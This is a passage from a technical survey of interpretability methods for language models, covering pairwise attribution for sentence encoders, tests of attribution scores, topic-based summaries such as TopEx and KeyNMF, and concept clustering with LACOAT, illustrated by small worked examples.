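The natural unit of explanation is therefore a pair of words, one from each text. The 0.4 for "flight" comes entirely from its pairing with "fare", and "flight" would score zero against a text that said only "low". The row totals don't show which pairs the scores come from, so "cheap" and "flight" look alike.

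Even this exact split doesn't predict the effect of deleting a word. "Cheap" and "flight" both have a total of +0.4, but deleting "cheap" lowers the cosine to 0.45, while deleting "flight" raises it to 0.89. This is because deleting a word also changes the length of its text's vector, which the split holds fixed. The dot product, which isn't divided by the vectors' lengths, would fall from 4 to 2 in both cases.

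### When word vectors depend on context

In a Transformer, the hidden state at "flight" also depends on "cheap". With mean pooling, one can still split the cosine exactly among pairs of final hidden states, but the shares then belong to positions rather than words. For example, if the hidden state at "good" in "not good" reflects the negation, it may closely match the hidden state at "bad". The split would then attribute this match to "good" and might attribute none of it to "not".

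The search model ColBERT calculates its score from such matches. It keeps a vector for every token instead of pooling them, finds the most similar document token for each query token, and adds up these similarities. *MaxSimE* displays similar matches for other language models. But an encoder that pools its hidden states doesn't calculate its score from the best matches, so they may not be the pairs that contribute most. In the four-word example, "cheap" matches "low" with a cosine of 1 and "flight" matches "fare" with 0.71, but "flight" and "fare" contribute twice as much to the similarity because their vectors are longer.

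### Integrated Jacobians

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, trace the similarity back through the network by extending integrated gradients to two inputs. (A Siamese encoder applies the same network to both.) Let *e* be the encoder and *f*(*a*, *b*) = *e*(*a*) · *e*(*b*) the dot product of the two embeddings. Each text also has a reference input, *r*ₐ or *r*_b, which serves as its baseline. The derivation starts from

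*f*(*a*, *b*) − *f*(*a*, *r*_b) − *f*(*r*ₐ, *b*) + *f*(*r*ₐ, *r*_b).

This is the formula for the interaction of two words, with whole texts in place of the words. Since *f* is a dot product, it equals

[*e*(*a*) − *e*(*r*ₐ)] · [*e*(*b*) − *e*(*r*_b)].

The method can therefore treat the two texts separately and combine the results at the end:

1. Move from *r*ₐ to *a* in *N* equal steps. At each step, calculate the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each component of the embedding changes with each component of the input.
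2. Average these tables to get the integrated Jacobian, *J*ₐ. As with integrated gradients, multiplying it by the distance *a* − *r*ₐ gives *e*(*a*) − *e*(*r*ₐ).
3. Do the same for *b*.
4. For component *i* of *a* and component *j* of *b*, calculate the score

*A*ᵢⱼ = (*a* − *r*ₐ)ᵢ × [Σₖ (*J*ₐ)ₖᵢ (*J*_b)ₖⱼ] × (*b* − *r*_b)ⱼ,

where *k* runs over the components of the embedding. Adding up the scores over the components of two tokens gives the score of that pair.

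A very small encoder shows how this method handles context. Suppose its embedding is a single number, *g* − 2*ng*, where *g* and *n* go from 0 to 1 as "good" and "not" go from absent to present. The embedding of "good" is then 1, and that of "not good" is −1. Suppose "bad" also has the embedding −1, so the dot product of "not good" and "bad" is 1. At a fraction α of the way from the empty text to "not good", *g* and *n* both equal α. The embedding therefore changes with *g* at a rate of 1 − 2α, which averages 0 over the path, and with *n* at a rate of −2α, which averages −1. The pair "not" and "bad" scores (−1) × (−1) = 1, and the pair "good" and "bad" scores 0 × (−1) = 0. The second score is 0 because "good" raises the embedding without "not" and lowers it with "not", and these effects cancel when averaged.

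### Exact and approximate versions

If both references had an embedding of zero, every term containing a reference would vanish and the pair scores would add up to *f*(*a*, *b*). Such an input is hard to find, so Möller and colleagues take a sequence of padding tokens, which models normally use as filler, and subtract its embedding from the embedding of every text. This gives the padding sequence an embedding of zero. The cosine is undefined for a zero vector, so they also replace it with the dot product. Both changes alter the similarities, and the model needs fine-tuning to adapt.

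Möller and colleagues describe the loss in performance as modest. For S-MPNet, their best model, the rank correlation with human ratings fell from 0.876 to 0.859. Both figures are for cosine similarity, but the pair scores explain the dot product. With the dot product, the fine-tuned model's correlation was only 0.826. The scores also explain the fine-tuned model, not the original.

The approximate version leaves the model unchanged and assumes that the terms containing a reference are small. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) cites a 2024 paper by Möller and colleagues which found that approximate and exact scores agree very well. Users can check the assumption for their own texts by embedding the references. If the dot product is 0.80 and the other three terms in the formula are 0.10,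 0.08 and 0.05, the pair scores add up to 0.80 − 0.10 − 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.67, which leaves 0.13 of the dot product not assigned to any pair.

Another difficulty is that the method can need many steps. With S-MPNet, 50 steps brought the sum to within about 0.005 of the similarity when the method scored the hidden states at layer 9. At layer 7, the method took 1,000 steps to reach an error of 0.002, and at shallower layers the error had not begun to settle after 2,500 steps. The method worked better on a RoBERTa model of the same depth, with an error of about 0.01 when it scored the input itself.

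For S-MPNet, the scores are therefore accurate only for hidden states fairly deep in the network. Möller and colleagues point out that these states still correspond to input tokens in their contexts, but a score for the position of "good" may include part of the effect of "not". The paper also calls the scores provably correct and faithful because they add up to the prediction, but as with integrated gradients, a correct total doesn't show that the method divided it correctly.

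### Relevance propagation for pairs

BiLRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation to similarity. It takes one component of a text's embedding at a time and traces its value back to the words. The score of a pair is

*R*(word, word′) = Σₘ *R*ₘ(word) × *R*ₘ(word′),

where *m* runs over the components and *R*ₘ is the relevance of a word for component *m*.

In the four-word example, the first component of "cheap flight" is 2, all from "flight", and the first component of "low fare" is 1, all from "fare". The pair "flight" and "fare" therefore scores 2. The second component of "cheap flight" comes from "cheap", and the second component of "low fare" comes equally from "low" and "fare", so "cheap" scores 1 with each. Dividing by 5 gives the same table as before. In a real network, the results depend on the propagation rules. Vasileiou and Eberle treat attention weights as constants, as CP-LRP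 does, and do the same with the divisor in each normalization step.

Computing the relevance scores for an embedding with 768 components requires 768 backward passes for each text. This took about two minutes per pair of texts on the researchers' graphics card. But the scores for one text don't depend on the other, so software can store a document's scores and reuse them for every query.

### Testing pair scores

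To test BiLRP on a model with a known strategy, Vasileiou and Eberle fine-tuned BERT to predict how many nouns two sentences share. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the correct counts on new sentences. They compared each method's table of pair scores with a table that marked the matching nouns. The average cosine similarity between the tables was 0.81 for BiLRP, 0.67 for a simple comparison of token embeddings, and 0.62 for a method that multiplies the two inputs by the second derivative of the similarity, the pairwise counterpart of input times gradient. This is good evidence for BiLRP on a simple matching task, but not for judgements of meaning. The comparison did not include integrated Jacobians.

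On ordinary sentences, they added up the pair scores for each word, rebuilt one sentence from its highest-scoring words, and measured the distance between its embedding and that of the full sentence. The distance shrank fastest with BiLRP's scores. But this test checks word scores rather than pair scores, and a word that preserves the embedding may not preserve the similarity. In the four-word example, the vector for "flight" is at a distance of 1 from the vector for "cheap flight", and the vector for "cheap" is at a distance of 2. Yet "cheap" has a cosine of 0.89 with "low fare", much closer to the original 0.8 than the 0.45 for "flight".

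Deleting the two words of a pair, separately and together, tests the pair more directly. For "flight" and "fare", the dot product is 4 with both words, 2 without "flight", 1 without "fare" and 1 without either. The interaction is 4 − 2 − 1 + 1 = 2, which equals the pair's contribution. With the cosine, the interaction is 0.46 and the pair's contribution is 0.40, again because deletion changes the vectors' lengths. The test doesn't require changing the model, but every pair needs its own deletions, and the texts may become ungrammatical.

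Removing the top five pairs can take out up to ten words, twice as many as removing the top five words. To compare pair scores with word scores fairly, Sun adjusts the number of selected explanations so that every method alters the same number of tokens.

Other tests compare the scores with human judgement, so they measure plausibility. *Similar, but why?* (Opitz, Michail and colleagues, 2026) used interaction scores from multilingual encoders to link words in English sentences to their translations in ten languages. It compared these links with human word alignments using the F1 score, which combines the share of proposed links that are correct with the share of correct links found. The best encoder scored 0.638, compared with 0.253 for linking words by position alone.

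The raw scores were too evenly spread to read easily, so another algorithm was needed to choose which words to link. For XLM-R, one of the encoders, F1 was 0.114 when the algorithm linked only words that were each other's strongest partner, and 0.494 when a different algorithm looked for the best overall matching of the two sentences. Much of the clear structure in a picture of these links can therefore come from the algorithm that chooses them.

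Shankar and colleagues made a similar comparison with CLIP, which embeds images and text in the same space. They used 18 pictures from a 1999 experiment in which people heard sentences such as "The boy will eat the cake" and looked at the cake before the speaker named it. In all four CLIP models tested, the scores favoured the expected object more after a verb like "eat" than after one like "move", and the difference was statistically significant. This pattern resembles human eye movements, but it doesn't show which words CLIP's similarity depends on. *Explaining Similarity In Vision-language Encoders With Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* proposes extending other tests to encoders like CLIP, including the pointing game, which checks whether the highest scores fall on a known object.

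### What sentence encoders match

A heat map that shows only the strongest token pairs can be a poor account of why a model gave two sentences their similarity score. Möller and colleagues applied integrated Jacobians to 1,000 sentence pairs from the STS benchmark. The top 5% of token pairs, ranked by absolute score, added up to 77% of the similarity on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. For some sentence pairs, the top token pairs added up to far more than the similarity, and for others their sum was negative. Bringing the standard deviation below 5% requires at least 78% of the token pairs, and bringing it below 2% requires at least 92%.

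Large scores of opposite sign help to explain this. At layer 11 of S-MPNet, 38% of the scores were negative. In one example, "poorly" reversed the meaning of a sentence and lowered the similarity. Scores for the final hidden states did not show this effect, and 95% of them were positive. It is unsettled how far negative scores can be trusted. Shankar and colleagues, citing the 2024 paper on the approximate version, call them unreliable and set them to zero, which also gave the best results in their experiment. If negative scores were set to zero for sentence encoders, the remaining scores would no longer add up to the similarity.

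Möller et al. and Vasileiou and Eberle both found that nouns and verbs contribute most to similarity. In SBERT, the largest total contributions came from pairs of nouns, nouns paired with verbs, and nouns paired with the separator token that closes a text. These totals cover the whole test set and so favor common types of word. They don't show that a typical noun matters more than a typical adjective. In BERT with mean pooling but no similarity training, the largest total came from the pair of separator tokens, which have no meaning to compare.

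BERT models without similarity training also relied heavily on identical or loosely related tokens. Multilingual BERT gave high relevance to the pair "train" and "waiting", and in a pair of German sentences it relied more on the repeated article "eine" than on the verb for eating. When one sentence was in English and the other in another language, it matched nouns with nouns and verbs with verbs less strongly. Its correlation with human ratings was also lower for these pairs (0.25 to 0.36) than for pairs in the same language (0.47 to 0.59).

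Models trained on similarity still partly rely on matching tokens. On biomedical sentences, SBERT's strongest pairs included "leukemia" with "leukemia" and "cancer" with "cancer". SGPT, a GPT-style model trained on similarity, gave more weight to the names of gene-regulating molecules. Vasileiou and Eberle suggest that matching general terms works for very similar sentences but not for dissimilar ones, where a negation or some other detail may determine how similar they are. All the models were less accurate on dissimilar sentences, which fits this explanation, though the collection has only 100 pairs.

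### Search results and differences

Literal matching matters in search because a document can repeat a query's words without answering it. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that embedding-based search models, called dense retrievers, can favour short texts, content near the start of a text and literal matches over factual evidence.

*Interpretability Analysis of Domain Adapted Dense Retrievers* (2025) applies integrated gradients to one text at a time. It replaces the query with padding tokens while leaving the document intact, then does the reverse. With the dot product and a baseline of zero, "cheap" and "flight" would score 2 each, matching the row totals of the four-word table. This shows which query words raised a document's score, but not whether "flight" matched "fare" or something irrelevant.

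*Explainable Semantic Textual Similarity via Dissimilar Span Detection* (2026) looks for the words that make two sentences less similar by substituting parts of one sentence into the other and embedding the result. If a substitution raises the similarity from 0.6 to 1.0, the gain is 0.4. The method works with any embedding model because it needs only similarity scores. It also measures the effect of an actual edit, although the gain depends on the new words as well as the ones they replace.

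### Encoders with built-in aspects

Developers can train an encoder whose vector has labelled parts instead of explaining a finished one. Opitz and colleagues let users define aspects of similarity, such as shared words or named entities, and reserve a block of components for each, for example 16. They train each block to reproduce the similarity measure for its aspect while keeping the overall similarity close to that of an existing encoder. Comparing two texts then gives a separate score for each aspect without further calculation. The scores can show, for example, that two texts have similar wording but mention different people.

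These scores come from the vector itself, but how well a block matches its label depends on its training. A block labelled "named entities" could learn to respond to capital letters if capitalization predicted the training scores well enough. The aspect scores also don't show which words produced them, so finding those words still requires an attribution method.

Opitz and colleagues' software can show how two sentences differ by converting each into a symbolic graph of events, participants and relations, then measuring how much the graphs overlap. For "Barack Obama holds a talk" and "Hillary Clinton holds a talk", the overlap is 80% overall and 60% for named entities, because both names refer to a person but not the same one. This explains how similar the graphs are, but an embedding model may score the sentences quite differently.

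*Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) and *Xetrieval* (2026) look for such aspects in the embeddings of search models instead of choosing them in advance. Both papers break each embedding into a small number of active features and describe these features in words.

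## Can word scores be summarised by topics learned from text?

A heat map covers one text. A developer who wants to know what a model relies on across thousands of texts may have scores for tens of thousands of different words, too many to read. One way to shorten the list is to group the words into corpus topics and add up the scores in each group. The sums are easy to read, but the topics usually come from a separate program that uses no information about the model.

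### How a topic model finds topics

The best-known topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, start from an imaginary way of writing a document. The writer first chooses the proportions of the topics, then, for each word, picks a topic in those proportions and a word from that topic. The probability of a word is therefore

*p*(word) = Σ *p*(topic | document) × *p*(word | topic),

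where the sum runs over the topics. Suppose that the sport topic gives "goal" a probability of 0.4 and "keeper" 0.6, while the business topic gives "goal" 0.1 and "market" 0.9. In a document that is 70% sport and 30% business, the probability of "goal" is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.31. To find the topics, an algorithm works backwards and looks for the word probabilities that make the actual documents most likely. The user fixes the number of topics in advance and usually names them afterwards by looking at their top words. LDA ignores the order of the words.

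Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) starts from a table *M* with a row for each document and a column for each word, filled for example with word counts. It approximates this table by the product of two smaller ones,

*M* ≈ *WH*,

where *W* contains the weight of each topic in each document and *H* the weight of each word in each topic. The algorithm adjusts both to minimise the sum of the squared differences between *M* and *WH*. If a document has a weight of 1 for sport and 2 for business, and "goal" has a weight of 4 in sport and 1 in business, the reconstructed count of "goal" is 1 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 6. No weight may be negative, so one topic can't cancel words that another has added. Unlike LDA's proportions, these weights aren't probabilities.

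### From word scores to topic scores

Suppose that an attribution method gives three words of a news report the scores +0.6 for "goal", +0.3 for "keeper" and −0.2 for "market". "Keeper" belongs only to sport and "market" only to business, but "goal" belongs to both. In the LDA example its probability is 0.4 in sport and 0.1 in business, so if the two topics are equally common, 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8 of it belongs to sport and 0.2 to business. Each topic then gets the matching share of each word's score:

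| Word | Score | Share for sport | Share for business |
|---|---|---|---|
| "goal" | +0.60 | +0.48 | +0.12 |
| "keeper" | +0.30 | +0.30 | 0 |
| "market" | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Total | +0.70 | +0.78 | −0.08 |

Each word's shares add up to its score, so the topic scores also add up to 0.70. If the word scores satisfy completeness, the topic scores do too.

The division between topics is less certain than the total. If business articles were four times as common as sport articles, "goal" would be split equally between the two topics, since 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.1 × 0.8. Sport would then get 0.60 and business 0.10. The split could also depend on context. In a report that is 90% sport, about 97% of "goal" would go to sport, which gives sport 0.88 and business −0.18. The business score can therefore be positive or negative even though the language model and the word scores stay the same.

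A topic score also doesn't match the effect of any edit. The topic score of 0.78 includes 80% of the score of "goal", but nobody can delete 80% of a word from a text, and the full scores of "goal" and "keeper" add up to 0.9.

### Comparing models with TopEx

Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2023), in *TopEx*, use this kind of summary to compare language models. Their method, TopEx, computes Shapley values for the words of every text in a collection, combines them into one importance score for each word, and adds up the scores by topic:

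importance of topic = Σ *p*(topic | word) × importance of word.

The topics can come from LDA or from a ready-made dictionary such as LIWC, which sorts words into categories like anxiety or positive emotion. Words that belong to no topic form their own group.

For their main results, the researchers averaged the absolute values of each word's scores, which loses the signs. In the example above, sport would still get 0.78, but business would get 0.12 + 0.20 = 0.32, and the total would be 1.10 instead of 0.70. They also describe a variant that first adds up the signed scores within each text, which preserves the total. They call the result a faithful explanation, but a correct total isn't enough to make an explanation faithful.

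They fine-tuned GPT-2 and DistilRoBERTa, a smaller version of the language model RoBERTa, on three tasks: predicting the star ratings of Yelp reviews, detecting emotions in short texts, and guessing the age and gender of bloggers. The table gives some topics' shares of the total importance.

| Prediction | Topic | DistilRoBERTa | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five stars | Atmosphere | 6.5% | 6.1% |
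| Five stars | Reviewing | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Fear | Negative emotion | 16.1% | 7.1% |
| Joy | Positive emotion | 16.1% | 10.7% |

On the Yelp reviews, the same three topics ranked highest for both models. The largest differences were in dining, which contributed more to DistilRoBERTa's predictions, and negativity, which contributed more to GPT-2's. Havaldar and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may recognise bad reviews by their negative words, while DistilRoBERTa has learned how people describe a five-star meal. However, both differences are only about 1.2 percentage points, and without retraining each model several times, one can't tell whether they come from the type of model or from chance in training. Because the scores are absolute values, they also don't show whether the negative words counted for or against five stars.

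The differences for emotions are much larger, even though both models detected fear with an accuracy of 99.1%. The differences may be real, but noise could also contribute, because small random scores on irrelevant words add up when a method ignores their signs. A model with noisier scores would then seem to rely less on every relevant topic. One could test this by removing the emotion words from the texts and comparing how much the two models' predictions change.

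The LDA topics also exclude the 100 most frequent words in each dataset, which the researchers removed before fitting the topics. In English reviews, these words would normally include "not", so a summary by topic can leave out one of the words that matter most to whether a review is positive or negative.

Common categories are even more useful when the models' inputs share no words. In *Comparing Styles across Languages*, Havaldar, Pressimone and colleagues (2023) studied politeness in English, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. They asked native speakers to rate 22,800 comments by Wikipedia editors from −2 (rude) to 2 (polite), and fine-tuned multilingual models to predict the ratings. For each category of words, such as apologies, they averaged the words' signed Shapley values. Expressions of gratitude and apology indicated politeness in all four languages, while words like "bro" and "mate"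 counted as rude in English and polite in Japanese.

The categories came from earlier lists of English and Chinese words. To extend them to Spanish and Japanese, Havaldar and colleagues translated the lists and added words with similar embeddings. Using politeness scores from a language model, they then dropped any word whose link with politeness didn't match that of its category. This filtering makes the average for a category easier to interpret, but it also produces part of the agreement among the category's words.

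### KeyNMF and resemblance

Other methods combine language models with topics and produce similar lists of weighted words, but their weights don't measure a word's effect on an output. Some start from document embeddings. KeyBERT, a program for finding keywords, embeds a document and each of its words or phrases separately, then ranks the words or phrases by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the document's.

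Kristensen-McLachlan, Hicke and colleagues (2024), in *Context is Key(NMF)*, turn such keywords into topics:

1. For each document, select the *N* words that are most similar to it, for example 15.
2. Make a table *M* of documents and words that contains these similarities, with 0 for every other word and for negative similarities.
3. Apply NMF to the table, so that *M* ≈ *WH*.

They developed this method, KeyNMF, to follow topics in Chinese-language news sites in Europe before the 2024 European Parliament elections. Its topics had less overlap in their top words than those of LDA or ordinary NMF. On a scale where 1 means no overlap, KeyNMF scored 0.84 to 0.93 across the five sites, LDA 0.41 to 0.61 and ordinary NMF 0.60 to 0.74. Two other measures tested coherence, which is how closely a topic's words are related. KeyNMF did better than LDA on all five sites by the first measure and on four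 by the second, though the second probably favours KeyNMF because it uses the same embedding model that selects KeyNMF's keywords. Compared with other recent topic models, KeyNMF had mixed results.

These tests evaluate topics, and KeyNMF may well be a good way to find them. But its weights measure how similar each word is to the text, not how much the word influences the model's output. In the small encoder from the previous section, "not good" and "bad" both have the embedding −1, and "good" has the embedding 1. The cosine similarity with the text "not good" is therefore 1 for "bad" and −1 for "good", even though the text contains "good" and not "bad".

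A KeyNMF keyword always occurs in the document, but it may not have affected the document's embedding. The embedding model that Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues used processes only the first 128 tokens of an article. By the definition in step 1, a word that first appears after that point can still be a keyword, even though removing it would leave the embedding unchanged.

### Topics fitted to a model's predictions

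Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Bayesian Inference to Uncover the Latent Themes of Large Language Models*, fit topics to what a language model predicts instead of to the words of the documents. Their starting point is the idea that a model's prediction can be described as a mixture over latent topics θ:

*p*(next word | context) = ∫ *p*(next word | θ) *p*(θ | context) dθ.

They acknowledge that language models don't explicitly learn such topics, so they train a separate topic model to approximate the formula. At each position in a text, it works as follows:

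1. A small network, the encoder, takes the language model's hidden state at the last token and estimates a probability distribution over mixes of topics.
2. The topic model draws a mix θ from this distribution and combines the topics' word weights in those proportions to predict the next word.
3. Training adjusts the encoder and the topics to minimise

−Σ *p*_LM(word) log *p*(word | θ) + λ × (distance of the estimated distribution from a prior).

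The first term is smallest when the topic model's probabilities match the language model's, *p*_LM. The second term keeps the mixes close to a distribution chosen in advance, and λ sets its strength. The topic model covers only the 2,000 most frequent words in each collection because it is too small to reproduce the language model's full vocabulary.

The researchers applied the method to Llama 3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, and asked GPT-4o to rate from 1 to 3 how closely each topic's words were related. With 50 topics, the average rating for news articles was 2.74, against 2.44 for the best of five other topic models. The lead was smaller on the other two collections, and with 100 topics one of the older models scored slightly higher on encyclopedia entries (2.78 against 2.76). The topics also differ in kind from LDA's. One contained "crime, drama, thriller, romance, comedy", words that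 could replace one another in a sentence, as one would expect from a method that learns from next-word predictions.

The topics were also useful for choosing examples for a prompt. The researchers asked the model to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 classes and showed it the five solved examples whose topic mixes were most similar to the new entry's. Accuracy was 74%, compared with 66% when they chose examples by the model's full next-token probabilities and 53% when they used its hidden states. On a summarisation task, topics and full probabilities gave similar results.

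The fitted topics describe the language model's output, but they don't measure which input words influenced it. Suppose that after "The keeper saved the", the model gives high probability to words like "penalty" and "shot", and the topic model summarises this as 90% sport. That summary describes the kind of word likely to come next, but doesn't show whether "keeper" or "saved" made it likely. An attribution method could score each input word by its effect on the sport share, but the scores would then reflect the topic model's encoder as well as the language model.

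An experiment in the paper supports this reading. When Li and colleagues replaced the hidden states with embeddings from SBERT, a separate sentence encoder, they still got topics rated 2.45, about as good as the best of the older methods. The paper's encoder can therefore learn the link between texts and predictions from vectors that the language model never computed. So being able to fit topics to a model's predictions is weak evidence that the model uses those topics to make its predictions.

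In a successor, *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models*, Li, Abaskohi and colleagues (2026) instruct a language model to label a document's theme with a single word. They take the model's logits for 2,000 vocabulary words without generating the label, divide the logits by 3 and apply the softmax function. The division makes the resulting probabilities more even. For two words with logits of 6 and 3, it changes them from 95% and 5% to 73% and 27%. These probabilities serve as the document's description, and a topic model learns to reproduce them. For a newsgroup post about an ice-hockey trade, the target words include "hockey", which doesn't occur in the post.

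The researchers combined three types of topic model with five language models. In all 15 combinations, documents with the same main topic shared a human-assigned label more consistently than they did with any earlier method tested. But the targets describe how the language model answers the labelling prompt. If the same model were judging whether a post was sarcastic, the post's theme might still be "hockey", regardless of what the judgement depended on.

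### Topic-word tables read from attention

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as Attention-Informed NTM and Topic Modeling as long-input Generation*, look inside the model while it writes a list of topics. They gave Qwen3-8B 48 short New York Times texts in one prompt and asked for six topics. For every token of the answer, they recorded how much attention it paid to each token of the prompt in the last layer, averaged over the attention heads. They made two tables from these weights:

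- To link a topic to a document, they took the largest attention weights between the topic's tokens and the document's tokens, and averaged them.
- To link a topic to a word, they averaged the attention from the topic's tokens to that word and subtracted the word's average over all topics. They then rescaled the results within each topic to run from 0 to 1.

Subtracting each word's average attention across topics makes the word table show how the topics differ. If "election" gets an attention of 0.04 from politics and 0.01 each from sport and business, its average is 0.02, so its score is +0.02 for politics and −0.01 for each of the others. A word that gets equal attention from every topic scores 0 at this step, even if the model's output depended on it for all of them.

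Each document was assigned to the topic with the strongest link, and another language model judged 26 of the 48 assignments correct. Twelve documents fitted none of the six topics, so at most 36 assignments could have been correct. If each of those 36 documents fitted only one topic, random assignment would get about six right, so the attention weights clearly contain information about which documents belong to which topic. However, 26 was the best result after trying several numbers of weights to average on the same documents. For the word table, the paper reports only that the top words looked mostly relevant.

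These tables show where the model attended as it generated each topic. Given the dispute over attention weights, they can't count as evidence of what the topics depended on. Xu and colleagues also warn that topics later in the list may receive weaker attention because of their position. To measure influence, they would have to remove a document or word from the prompt and check whether the model still produced the topic.

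The accuracy of the assignments can't answer this question, because a method can assign documents well without using the model's internals. The same paper tests a method that matches generated topics to documents only by the similarity of their texts. With six large models, including GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.1, a judging model accepted 70% to 94% of its assignments. These percentages aren't comparable with those from the attention experiment, which used different models and documents.

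### Does the model have to use the topics?

The main objection to summaries like TopEx is that the topics come from the corpus, and the model may not use them. LDA would find a sport topic in a collection of news without using the language model at all. Blei and colleagues make "no epistemological claims" for their topics beyond their use in representing probability distributions over words. A sport score of 0.78 could come from a classifier that responds to sport in general or from one that has learned only the words "goal" and "keeper". One can tell them apart by replacing "keeper" with "striker" or "referee" and running the classifier again.

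The objection is weaker if the topics are part of the model's input. Chaudhary, Schütze and Gupta (2020) built such a language model in *Explainable and Discourse Topic-aware Neural Language Understanding*. A topic model computes the topics of the surrounding document, and the network combines them with its own output vector before it predicts each word. This can help it interpret a word like "chip" when the sentence alone is ambiguous. Changing the topics can therefore change the prediction directly, though training determines how much weight they get.

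Havaldar and colleagues reply, in effect, that shared topics make models comparable. Themes taken from one model's hidden states may have no counterpart in another model. Scores for individual words can be compared across models, but there are too many of them. A fixed set of topics gives every model the same short list of categories, much as a census uses the same list of occupations for every town.

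Corpus topics are therefore useful for comparing models, but different topic scores are stronger evidence than equal ones. If two models get different scores for a topic on the same texts, with the same weights for combining the words, their scores for at least one word must differ. Equal topic scores don't show that the word scores are the same. For example, a second model with scores of 0 for "goal", 0.78 for "keeper" and −0.08 for "market" would get the same topic scores as the first, 0.78 for sport and −0.08 for business, even though the first relies most on "goal". A developer who finds a difference between two models can list the words behind it, remove them from some of the texts, and check whether the models respond differently.

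## Can themes be found inside the model and words traced through them?

Unlike corpus topics, internal themes come from the model itself. Researchers usually find them by running the model on many texts, recording its hidden states, and looking for recurring directions or clusters. They can then trace a word's effect in two steps, from the word to the themes it activates and from those themes to the output.

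### From words to themes to a logit

One can write the final hidden state *h* as a sum of theme directions plus a residual:

*h* = Σₖ *a*ₖ*d*ₖ + *r*.

Here *d*ₖ is the direction of theme *k*, *a*ₖ is its activation (how strongly the theme is present), and *r* is the part of *h* that the themes leave unexplained. A token's logit is the dot product of *h* and that token's column *w* in the output matrix, so it splits in the same way:

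logit = Σₖ *a*ₖ*b*ₖ + *w* · *r*, where *b*ₖ = *w* · *d*ₖ.

The number *b*ₖ is the theme's weight on the logit. To bring in the words, one treats each activation *a*ₖ as a target and applies an ordinary attribution method to it. If the method satisfies completeness and gives word *i* the score φᵢₖ for theme *k*, then

logit = Σᵢ Σₖ φᵢₖ*b*ₖ + *w* · *r*.

Each product φᵢₖ*b*ₖ is the effect of one word through one theme.

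Suppose a model judges the sentiment of "a dark comedy about murder", and the target is the logit of "positive". The two themes are menace, with a weight of −1.0, and humour, with a weight of +0.8. "Dark" adds 1.6 to menace and 2.0 to humour, "comedy" adds 1.0 to humour, and "murder" adds 0.4 to menace. The residual contributes 0.1.

| | Through menace | Through humour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
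| "dark" | −1.6 | +1.6 | 0 |
| "comedy" | 0 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| "murder" | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Residual | – | – | +0.1 |
| Total | −2.0 | +2.4 | +0.5 |

"Dark" is the strongest word in both themes, but its total is 0. Deleting it would not change the logit, because menace would fall to 0.4 and humour to 1.0, giving −0.4 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.5. Its leave-one-out and Shapley values would both be 0, and a reader of the heat map would mistake it for a word that contributes to neither theme.

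The calculation assumes a linear readout, where the logit is a weighted sum of the theme activations. This is nearly true for the final hidden state, but most language models divide that state by a measure of its length before computing the logits, so each theme's weight depends on how strong the others are. For themes in earlier layers, attention and feed-forward blocks come between the theme and the logit, so *b*ₖ is only an estimate, such as a gradient.

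The calculation also assumes that every activation is zero at the baseline. If menace had an activation of 0.3 with no review, the words would account for only 1.7 of the 2.0, and −0.3 of the logit would come from the baseline. The residual can also depend on the words, and the algebra does not limit its size.

### Clusters of hidden states

The word "trump" can be a verb, a family name or part of the name of a tower, and a heat map that highlights it doesn't show which of these the model took it for. Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, address this with a method called LACOAT, which has four modules:

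1. ConceptDiscoverer runs the model on its training data and clusters the hidden states of the words in each layer. It starts with every hidden state on its own and keeps merging the two clusters whose union adds least to the spread within clusters. To save computation, it skips words that occur fewer than five times and takes 20 random occurrences of each remaining word. The user sets the number of clusters, here 400 or 600.
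2. PredictionAttributor applies integrated gradients with 500 points and keeps the top tokens that together make up half of the total attribution.
3. ConceptMapper, a logistic regression classifier trained on the clusters, assigns the hidden state of each of these tokens to a cluster.
4. PlausiFyer shows ChatGPT the text and the members of the cluster and asks what they have in common. The prompt leaves out the model's prediction.

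LACOAT can reveal differences between models that produce the same output. Given the same input, two models chose the same correct label, but the hidden state of the key word fell into a broad cluster of financial terms in one model and a small cluster of units of measurement in the other.

However, each hidden state belongs to a single cluster, so "dark" could count as menace or as humour but not both. In the last layer of the sentiment classifiers, the special token that stands for the whole text received the highest attribution, so the explanation was a cluster of similar reviews and didn't identify individual words. ConceptMapper was also less accurate in the last layer of BERT's sentiment classifier, where it predicted the right cluster for 68% of held-out hidden states, compared with 100% in layer 2. The right cluster was among its top five predictions for 94% of the last-layer states.

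To test whether the clusters affect the output, Yu and colleagues averaged the hidden states in the most important cluster and subtracted that average from the special token's final hidden state. For comparison, they subtracted random vectors of the same length. The table shows the results for RoBERTa.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Labels changed | Labels changed by random vectors |
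|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 96.31% | 55.91% | 43.98% | 0.14% |
| Toxic comments | 91.55% | 51.78% | 46.44% | 0.13% |
| Sentence pairs | 87.69% | 82.08% | 8.83% | 0.55% |

The random vectors are a weak control. In the 768 dimensions of RoBERTa's hidden states, a random vector is almost perpendicular to whatever direction separates the labels. Also, 95% of the clusters in the last layer of RoBERTa's sentiment classifier came almost entirely from positive reviews or almost entirely from negative ones. Subtracting the average of such a cluster removes much of what the whole class has in common. To show that this particular cluster mattered, one would have to subtract the average of another cluster from the same class and find a smaller effect.

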